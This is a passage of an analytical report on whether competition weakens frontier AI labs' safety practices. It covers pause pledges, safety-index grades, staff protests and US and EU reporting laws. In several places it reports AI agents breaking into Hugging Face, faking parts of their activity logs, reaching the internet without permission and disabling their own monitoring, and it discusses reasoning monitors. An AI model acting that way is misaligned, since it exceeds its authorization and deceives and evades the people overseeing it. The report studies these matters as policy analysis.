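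Karnofsky also doubts that labs are conditional cooperators. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning", though he doesn't name them. If he is right, making it easier for labs to observe each other would not be enough to sustain a pause, because some would speed up when they saw others slow down. In Gan's main case, by contrast, rivals slow down somewhat when one lab does.

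### Did people rely on the promise?

Critics object that Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise than it was willing to keep. Karnofsky largely concedes this, writing that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic is responsible for it. He had never considered a voluntary pause a main goal of such policies, and was frustrated that people saw every loosening of them as dishonorable.

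A promise to stop is useful mostly because others act on it. A government that believes the promise may see less need for a law, an engineer may choose one employer over another, and a rival may write a similar promise into its own policy. They all have reason to feel misled if the company withdraws the promise before making any sacrifice to keep it. A pledge is also supposed to bind a company when it would rather not be bound. Karnofsky replies that a company can't foresee what will be safest, and that abandoning the pledge at the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to the other labs.

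Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI but giving their own views, reacted badly at first and became more positive as they studied the change. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exit, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and add other safeguards. They preferred the third option, and valued the new reports on internal models, which no other lab published in a structured way.

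They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown everyone that the company took the danger seriously, whereas reporting that the risk is too high and then justifying the release would attract far less attention. They worried less than other critics because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. But a promise that few people believe can still have an effect, because a lab has to answer for breaking it. In the five-lab model, a lab that drops the promise would lose less standing by going ahead.

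Williams and Freund also named promises Anthropic could have made on its own with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level of ability. They argued that if only common rules can solve the problem, the company should campaign harder for them. Their final verdict depended partly on whether other labs would copy the new reports or only the weaker promises.

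### What the other labs wrote

OpenAI made its safeguards conditional ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases an unprotected high-risk system, but OpenAI promises to keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI (2026) said in May that this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

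OpenAI can therefore use its exception only after someone else releases a dangerous system, and it must tell the public when it does so. Both conditions help a norm survive, because other labs can see what happened and respond. The framework still provides for halting development at its highest danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute, although the company's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisers.

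Under its framework, updated in April 2026, Google takes rivals into account less visibly. It weighs its own model's risk against what other public models can do, whether or not a rival has broken a rule. An outsider who sees only the final judgment may not know how much the comparison mattered. The institute's panel found that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of the framework.

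The April update weakened Google DeepMind's promise to stop, but it also tightened one safeguard. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the changes, reports that the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers such as criminals. The commentary calls the framework better overall but criticizes its reliance on internal judgment.

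Meta also published a new framework that April. It classifies a risk as critical if, for example, further development of a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. The institute's panel found that Meta had also backed away from its promise to pause, and that its framework gave the board no power over releases. One reviewer saw the same weakness in all the developers' frameworks: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

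Each of these clauses is defensible on its own, since a precaution that protects nobody is hard to justify. But together they make the strictest labs' precautions depend on what the least strict labs do. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had no published safety framework when the institute collected its evidence, and xAI's framework had no procedure for linking a dangerous result to a decision about release. The effect has been limited so far because a careless rival must also have a model dangerous enough to matter. The clauses become easier to invoke as those companies catch up.

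### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The institute's finding on pause pledges comes from the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies. The reviewers used evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, including the companies' safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall, late 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
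|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Small changes in the overall grades mean little. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for another C+. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on harmful incidents and military use. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and some did not grade every area.

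The report concludes that four labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) have "weakened or voided" their earlier promises to stop on their own if a model comes close to a danger line. A lab can lead on safety and still lower the standard that others feel bound to meet. Anthropic's framework received the highest grade of the nine because it was the most detailed and had the most outside checks, yet one reviewer judged that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

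The reviewers are not neutral about advanced AI. Axios pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risks, and that several prominent panel members, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, share its concerns. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures the company's opinions more than its safety work. Mistral complained that the index penalizes companies that let customers download and adapt their models.

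These biases affect the grades more than the finding on pledges, which anyone can check by reading the policies. Anthropic's new policy drops the promise made in the old one, and OpenAI's policy contains an exception. However, "weakened or voided" groups OpenAI's narrow exception with Anthropic's much larger change.

### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision to drop the pause pledge. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and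 the psychologist Steven Pinker. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

The number of signatures shows that breaking such a promise still damages a lab's reputation somewhat, as it must if the promise is to work as a norm. But the statement is weak evidence of support for a stricter pause pledge, because the signers disagree about whether AI should slow down and can hardly all have wanted one. The statement is also not fully independent of the index, since one signer, Max Tegmark, chairs the Future of Life Institute.

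The statement singled out Anthropic, the company with the best grade in that index. There is a case for this, because Anthropic had made the strongest promise and gained the most credit for it. But other labs may conclude that it is safer never to promise a pause, or to weaken a promise without explaining why.

### Holding back without a pledge

The best evidence that labs still hold back comes from OpenAI. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks. In November OpenAI wrote that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

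OpenAI did this without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 that September and released another model on November 9, so the delay came during a close race. This is evidence against the view that competition leaves labs no room for restraint.

However, the decision was a smaller sacrifice than a real pause would be. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It gave up one version of a product, and nothing suggests that it stopped developing more capable models. The decision may also have been largely in OpenAI's own interest, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, and the Hugging Face attack was still recent. OpenAI admitted in its system card that the new model did not solve every problem.

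Anthropic has also held back a model, Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. The company judged it too dangerous for unrestricted release, and in June 2026 it released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. By then Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause. In both cases the lab delayed or restricted one model because of a danger it had found in tests. Neither case shows that a lab would stop for a year, with nothing else to sell, if it could not prove that its next model was safe.

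Labs also hold back less formally, by keeping their models' written reasoning readable. Many models work through a problem in words before they act, and people or monitoring programs can search those words for signs of misconduct. A lab could lose this safeguard by letting models reason in a form that only machines can follow, or by punishing suspicious thoughts until a model stopped writing them down. Some of the institute's reviewers doubt that the words reveal a model's real reasoning. Where the words do reveal it, a lab that follows the norm has to pass up a faster or cheaper method that its rivals might adopt. Rivals can't watch each other's training, so a lab could abandon the norm for months before anyone noticed.

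## Is competition the cause, and can it also strengthen a norm?

Anthropic says it dropped its pause pledge because it expected its rivals not to hold back. That is weak evidence, since blaming competitors sounds better than admitting that a promise had become burdensome. The case that competition causes labs to weaken their safety practices would be stronger if they did so soon after a rival gained on them and not before. It would be stronger still if labs in a close race weakened their practices more than labs with a safe lead or no hope of catching up, and if the people who made the decisions named rivals as the reason, preferably in documents they never meant to publish. Other causes would also have to explain these facts less well than competition does.

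### What the timing shows

The timing of events in early 2025 is consistent with competition being the cause. On January 20, DeepSeek released R1, a cheap Chinese model that came close to OpenAI's best. Within three months, Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a system card, and the Financial Times had reported shorter testing at OpenAI and tighter publishing rules at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had also added its exception for careless rivals, which drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

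But Anthropic had already widened its exception for rivals in October 2024, before R1 appeared. Labs also went back to publishing cards regularly in 2026, although competition had not eased. If competition alone determined how much labs disclosed, the cards should have become rarer.

Comparing labs by their scores on a transparency index doesn't show much about the effect of competition, since the researchers who compile the index attribute most of the differences to how much each company cares about openness. It would be more useful to check whether a single lab tests for less time when a rival is about to release a model, but that would require internal schedules that outsiders don't have.

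Some of the best evidence comes from staff. Samuel Marks, the Anthropic researcher who rebuked xAI in 2025, wrote in a personal capacity in September 2026 that companies keep developing AI they consider dangerous because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). However, he was not explaining why any lab dropped a particular safety practice.

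### Four other explanations

Authors and publishers have sued several labs for training models on their work, and a lab that describes its training data may give them evidence. Fear of such lawsuits is probably one reason labs disclose little about their data. It may also explain some of the low scores in the transparency index, which covers data as well as safety. But that fear gives a lab no reason to hide test results showing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, or to weaken a pledge to pause.

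Concern about misuse better explains why labs leave out details than why they withhold whole documents. A lab worried about attackers can publish a card with the dangerous passages removed, as Anthropic does with its risk reports. Neither Google nor OpenAI cited misuse when they released models without cards in 2025.

A more serious rival explanation is that government pressure weakened. On the day DeepSeek released R1, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government. Because the two events coincided, their timing can't be used to separate the effects of competition from those of weaker government pressure. Government pressure is also consistent with the recovery in 2026, because by then California and the European Union had started to require some of the reporting that labs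 had neglected.

The US government was still putting pressure on AI labs in June 2026, when it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take models offline, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The White House had first threatened the controls after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. The controls concerned who could use Anthropic's models, so they gave labs little reason to publish more or promise a pause.

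Labs might also drop tests that are no longer informative. This problem clearly affected Anthropic, whose models had become too capable for most of its tests of autonomy and its quick tests of biological knowledge. But a lab with outdated tests can build harder ones or admit that it doesn't know how dangerous its model is. Outdated tests also don't explain why several labs made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. And some tests still work. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the company's highest danger level for hacking.

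### Getting used to small lapses

People can also lower their standards without deciding to. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, after studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed all seven astronauts aboard. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable and the next approval easier to get. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers who wanted to wait because of the cold had to prove that flying was unsafe, when NASA should have had to prove that it was safe.

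Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI labs are drifting in the same way. They trace *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes to four mechanisms:

- Pressure to deliver shifts the burden of proof onto whoever asks for caution.
- People treat the absence of an accident as evidence of safety.
- Warnings get lost between departments.
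- Overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an example of a lost warning. In late May 2026, one of the company's teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Tests resumed, and agents broke into Hugging Face within a week.

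Normalization and competition can both be causes, because competition often creates the pressure to deliver. Boeing modified the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft because Airbus had announced the A320neo, and a modified plane would be quicker and cheaper to build. Boeing then judged each further compromise acceptable.

Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, so their cases can't show how often organizations drift without an accident or correct themselves in time. They concede that their evidence is consistent with labs learning under difficult conditions as well as with labs normalizing lapses. To distinguish these explanations, they propose coding each revision of the labs' safety policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if labs are learning, but follow competitive events and become more permissive if labs are normalizing lapses.

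The revisions so far are mixed. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 added or widened exceptions based on what rivals do, which fits normalization. OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August 2026 after the break-in, which fits learning. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision weakened a promise to stop but strengthened security.

The test also can't distinguish normalization from a deliberate decision to match rivals, because a lab would revise its policy after competitive events in either case. The difference is whether the people involved still regard the change as a departure. Anthropic announced its 2026 change, argued for it and admitted its downsides, so it looks like a deliberate choice. Normalization is a more convincing explanation for unannounced lapses inside a lab, such as leaving risky tests unmonitored.

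### The race to the top

Competition can also push labs to do more for safety. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026) credits competition with driving progress and giving people choice. The argument for a "race to the top" extends this to safety. One lab adopts a good practice and gains customers, recruits or the trust of officials, and its rivals copy it to avoid looking careless. In the five-lab model, each lab that joins raises the standing the others can gain by joining.

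The spread of safety frameworks seems to support this. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But governments were asking for such documents too. Britain requested safety policies from leading companies before its AI summit in November 2023. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before a summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft.

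The deadline explains this second wave better than the market does, because companies responding to customers would be unlikely to all finish in the same month. Anthropic's example still mattered, because it gave officials something concrete to ask for. Since then, exceptions that apply when a rival is careless have also spread. Labs may or may not have copied these from each other, but a weaker rule is at least as easy to copy as a strict one.

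Business customers may push AI companies to be more open. The most open companies in the transparency index sell mainly to businesses, which often have to explain to their own regulators how a product works. But Anthropic also earns most of its money from businesses and scored only in the middle, so demand from these customers may not be enough. They may also ask more about privacy and legal risk than about catastrophes, which would fit with labs leaving safety benchmarks out of their launch announcements.

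Outside testing is a more recent example. On September 12, 2026, the heads of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, but Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that they had yet to agree on what oversight by "embedded third-party evaluators" would mean. Nine weeks later OpenAI began a pilot with four such groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the pilot's procedures for resolving disputes and publishing findings. If rivals now feel obliged to admit evaluators on similar terms, that will be better evidence for a race to the top than the frameworks were.

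Competition can also lead labs to favor safety rules out of commercial self-interest. Stokel-Walker points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models cut into their commercial advantage. A rule that is expensive to follow may hurt a small competitor more than a large one. The warnings may still be correct, but a lab's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule serves the public.

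### Can staff enforce a norm?

Labs depend on a small number of skilled people, so their staff can punish them by leaving, objecting in public or choosing to work elsewhere. Jacob Coxon left and objected in public in early September 2026, after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as careful.

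Coxon gave up money by resigning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public at a value that could approach $2 trillion. He probably believed his complaint, since few people would give that up otherwise.

Marks and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, were still working there when they publicly backed parts of what Coxon wrote. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Their support made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

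*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after the researcher's post. Within a week, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that labs needed to pace development. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay the same day. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do.

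They faced other pressure besides the resignation. An election was less than two months away, members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their statements were either an attempt at regulatory capture or an election ploy.

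The labs' conduct since then doesn't clearly support either side. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that month, but in November both companies released new top models. They may have moved more slowly than they otherwise would have, but outsiders can't measure that. Amodei had also limited his proposal from the start, writing that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

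Staff can also act together, which avoids singling out one employer. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to such concerns. OpenAI gave other reasons in its announcement, but it also referred to "pacing" development. Forlini (2026) traced that word to a public letter by safety experts in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

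Most objections probably never get that far. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputations. Resignations can make this worse, because the people who leave over safety are the ones most likely to have spoken up. Refusing to join a lab may be a stronger sanction, since a lab notices when good candidates turn down its offers. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to the lab with the better reputation for safety. But there are no good figures on how many researchers choose a lab for that reason, so this influence is plausible but not demonstrated.

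### Did the Hugging Face break-in make safety pay?

Some people argue that the break-in gave labs a new commercial reason to invest in safety. After reading about agents attacking another company, a business may hesitate to give agents access to its own systems, so a lab with better-behaved agents could win its contracts. Misbehavior also became expensive for OpenAI. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for its investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build defenses. California later sued OpenAI.

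OpenAI's safeguards before the incident give the argument some support, because they protected its customers much better than they protected its own tests. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had programs that monitor a model's reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. Commercial pressure had apparently already led OpenAI to add safeguards where customers would notice if they were missing, and the break-in gave it a reason to extend them to its research.

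But the break-in also advertised the product. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it showed how good the company's models were at cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026). Some observers asked whether OpenAI had staged it, though Fortune found no evidence of that. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or interrupt its products, so a customer might conclude that the models were powerful and that the danger fell on other people.

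OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face breach, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that Altman said the same of the slowdown. The company had separately found that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and its framework committed it to pausing development at that level. TechSpot noted that the slowdown came just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down. Commercial interest, its earlier commitment, political pressure and real alarm would each have led OpenAI to much the same decision.

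Public figures are too sparse to show whether labs now spend more on safety. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That week ended just before OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, so the estimate would be a useful baseline if Anthropic published a later figure calculated in the same way. OpenAI says that monitoring now adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors, but it gives no earlier figure and no total. It also says it moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but not how many, so there is no usable evidence on hiring.

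Delays are easier to document. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the models the company planned to release. This stage of training rewards a model for good results. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, and the company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research. The sacrifice was real but short. OpenAI first judged Astra potentially critical on August 7 and had released it by September 9. It also began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28.

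### How strong is the evidence for each practice?

The argument that competition weakens safety norms is strongest for pause pledges, because labs wrote their concern about rivals into the policies. It is weaker for practices that take less of a lab's time or benefit the lab.

| Practice | Evidence that competition weakened it | Main reason for doubt | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause pledges | Written exceptions that refer to rivals, and Anthropic's stated reasons | Anthropic also faced security requirements it could not meet in time | Fairly strong |
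| Outside testing | Reports that OpenAI cut testing from months to days | Later figures aren't comparable, and some testers have gained access | Moderate for time, weak for access |
| Sharing safety research | Former Google DeepMind researchers' accounts of wariness about helping rivals | The leading labs still publish about as many papers | Suggestive |
| Publishing evaluations | Late and missing cards during the close race of 2025 | Government pressure changed at the same time, and cards returned while the race went on | Weak |
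| Reporting incidents | Nothing direct | Embarrassment and liability explain silence as well or better | Very weak |
| Training researchers | Nothing direct | Rivalry for staff may increase training | None so far |

Even "fairly strong" evidence means only that competition probably contributed, not that the pledges would have survived without it. Internal emails and release schedules could settle more of these cases than further public statements will, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of those records public.

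## What do laws now require, and what do they leave to norms?

Labs may have gone back to publishing system cards in 2026 partly because California had begun to require it. Since January 1, 2026, a large lab has risked a penalty of up to $1 million if it releases a powerful new model without summarizing its tests for catastrophic risks. Laws cover the other practices less fully. The European Union and California require reports of some serious incidents, and both have some rules about outside testing. No law requires a lab to share its safety research, train researchers, or promise to hold back a dangerous model, although California can penalize a lab that writes such a promise into its safety framework and then breaks it.

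### Three laws compared

Only two of the three main laws were in force in early December 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties | Companies supplying general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
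| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
| Highest penalty | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | Duties since August 2, 2025, fines since August 2, 2026 | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |

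The EU's law, as adopted in 2024, presumes systemic risk when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, or single steps of arithmetic. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so the EU's law covers more models. Its fines are also much larger. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the smallest company it counts as large earns in less than a day.

### The EU's duties and its voluntary code

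Every company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If the model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce that risk, and report serious incidents. Most of these extra duties are in *Article 55* of the Act. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that could seriously affect public health, safety or society as a whole.

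Most of this information goes to officials, not the public. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, a lab must test its model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and document the tests. Article 55 doesn't require the lab to publish the results.

The details are in a Code of Practice, which the Commission's AI Office published on July 10, 2025. Houthoff's *AI Act*, a law firm's summary, says that the Code is voluntary and that one of its three chapters, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Labs that sign this chapter agree to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model. They also agree to let independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find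 a qualified evaluator. Their first report on an incident is due within 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 10 days for a death.

In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral agreed to sign the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act. *Article 55* lets a lab show compliance by following the Code, and a lab that doesn't follow it must show compliance in another way the Commission finds adequate. Because a regulator can fine them, labs that ignore the Code are closer to nuclear operators than to chemical companies, which could ignore Responsible Care for years without a penalty.

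### How California turned a norm into a duty

California's legislature based SB 53 on what labs were already doing. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature credits the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry best practice, but adds that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". New York's law contains almost the same sentence.

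SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework covering ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks from using its models internally. The developer must follow this framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. It can make these disclosures in a system card.

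These rules would have made it harder for labs to excuse missing model cards as they did in 2025. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model, but SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Google justified releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card by calling the release experimental. Under SB 53, a model counts as released once outsiders can use it, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

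The required summaries cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition doesn't include harm to users' mental health, for example. A lab may also cut passages to protect trade secrets, security or the public. It must describe and justify each cut as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether the stated reason was true.

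Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using its own models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries. SB 53 also forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities, and large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections could help staff enforce a norm, since many keep quiet for fear of damaging their reputations. But they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

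Smaller companies have lighter duties. A developer that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million a year must publish basic facts about the model and report critical incidents, but does not have to publish its risk assessments. The clause that sets penalties also mentions only large developers. In the five-lab model, the lab most likely to defect first was an entrant with little reputation to lose, and such a company may well fall below the revenue threshold.

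### What New York adds

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced most of the act with text from California's law. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

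New York's amended law, set out in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still somewhat stricter than California's. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject in its framework. It must also file a statement with a new state office, naming its main owners and the people responsible for answering questions, and renew it every two years. Without a current statement, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Large developers share the cost of running the office, so it doesn't depend entirely on the state budget to pay staff to read their filings.

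The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that these rules may add reporting and publication requirements. New York could therefore require more detail as models change, without passing another law.

### The break-in that nobody had to report

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack did not trigger California's reporting duty. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

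SB 53 defines four kinds of critical incident. Three of them require harm: stealing or tampering with a model causes death or injury, a lab's loss of control over a model does so, or a catastrophic risk comes true. An attack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage fits none of these three. The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

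The break-in arguably belongs under the fourth kind, since the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. The law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. To count the incident, though, officials would also have had to conclude that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had disabled their monitoring. That case looks closer to the definition because it happened outside a test.

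The Medicare breach would probably fall outside the law as well. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped, because New York uses the same four definitions. If a lab's agents attack an organization, neither state requires the lab to tell that organization. The EU's Code sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, so it comes closer to covering such cases, if the Act applies to experimental models.

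A deadline also does little good if a lab doesn't notice the incident. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it realized it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. California's 15 days run from discovery, so a lab that monitors its agents badly gets more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well.

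The narrow definition was partly a compromise. A California State Assembly analysis describes late amendments that limited reportable incidents to those that cause harm and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes the earlier bill would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He was running for Congress when he said so and had reason to defend his first bill, but OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be strengthened too.

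Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The law keeps incident reports confidential, so she could hardly have found out from public records. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymized yearly summaries of these reports in 2027.

### Which practices are compulsory?

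Between them, the three laws turn one of the six practices largely into a duty and three into partial duties.

| Practice | What the laws require | What they leave to norms |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing evaluations | Summaries of tests for catastrophic risk at release, in California and soon New York | Full results, methods and tests for other harms |
| Reporting incidents | Reports to officials about the most serious cases | Lesser incidents, public reports and warnings to victims |
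| Outside testing | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part, and some actual testing under the EU's Code | In the United States, whether to have any, and everywhere much of the access and timing |
| Pause pledges | In California and soon New York, keeping to the lab's own framework | Whether to make a pledge at all |
| Sharing safety research | Nothing | All of it |
| Training researchers | Nothing | All of it |

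Labs still publish far more than SB 53 requires. A few pages of summaries would probably satisfy the law, but the leading labs' cards are far longer and include tests unrelated to catastrophes. If norms weakened, labs could cut most of what is in the longest cards without breaking the law.

Outside testing has less legal support. A lab could comply with California's law by publishing a framework that describes how it uses outside assessors, then reporting that none took part in a particular release. The omission would at least be public, so critics could object.

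The EU has the nearest thing to a compulsory pause. If the Commission finds a serious systemic risk, it can request that a company restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine the company for refusing. This power applies to models on the market and gives the Commission no clear way to stop a lab from training a more dangerous one.

### A reason to promise less

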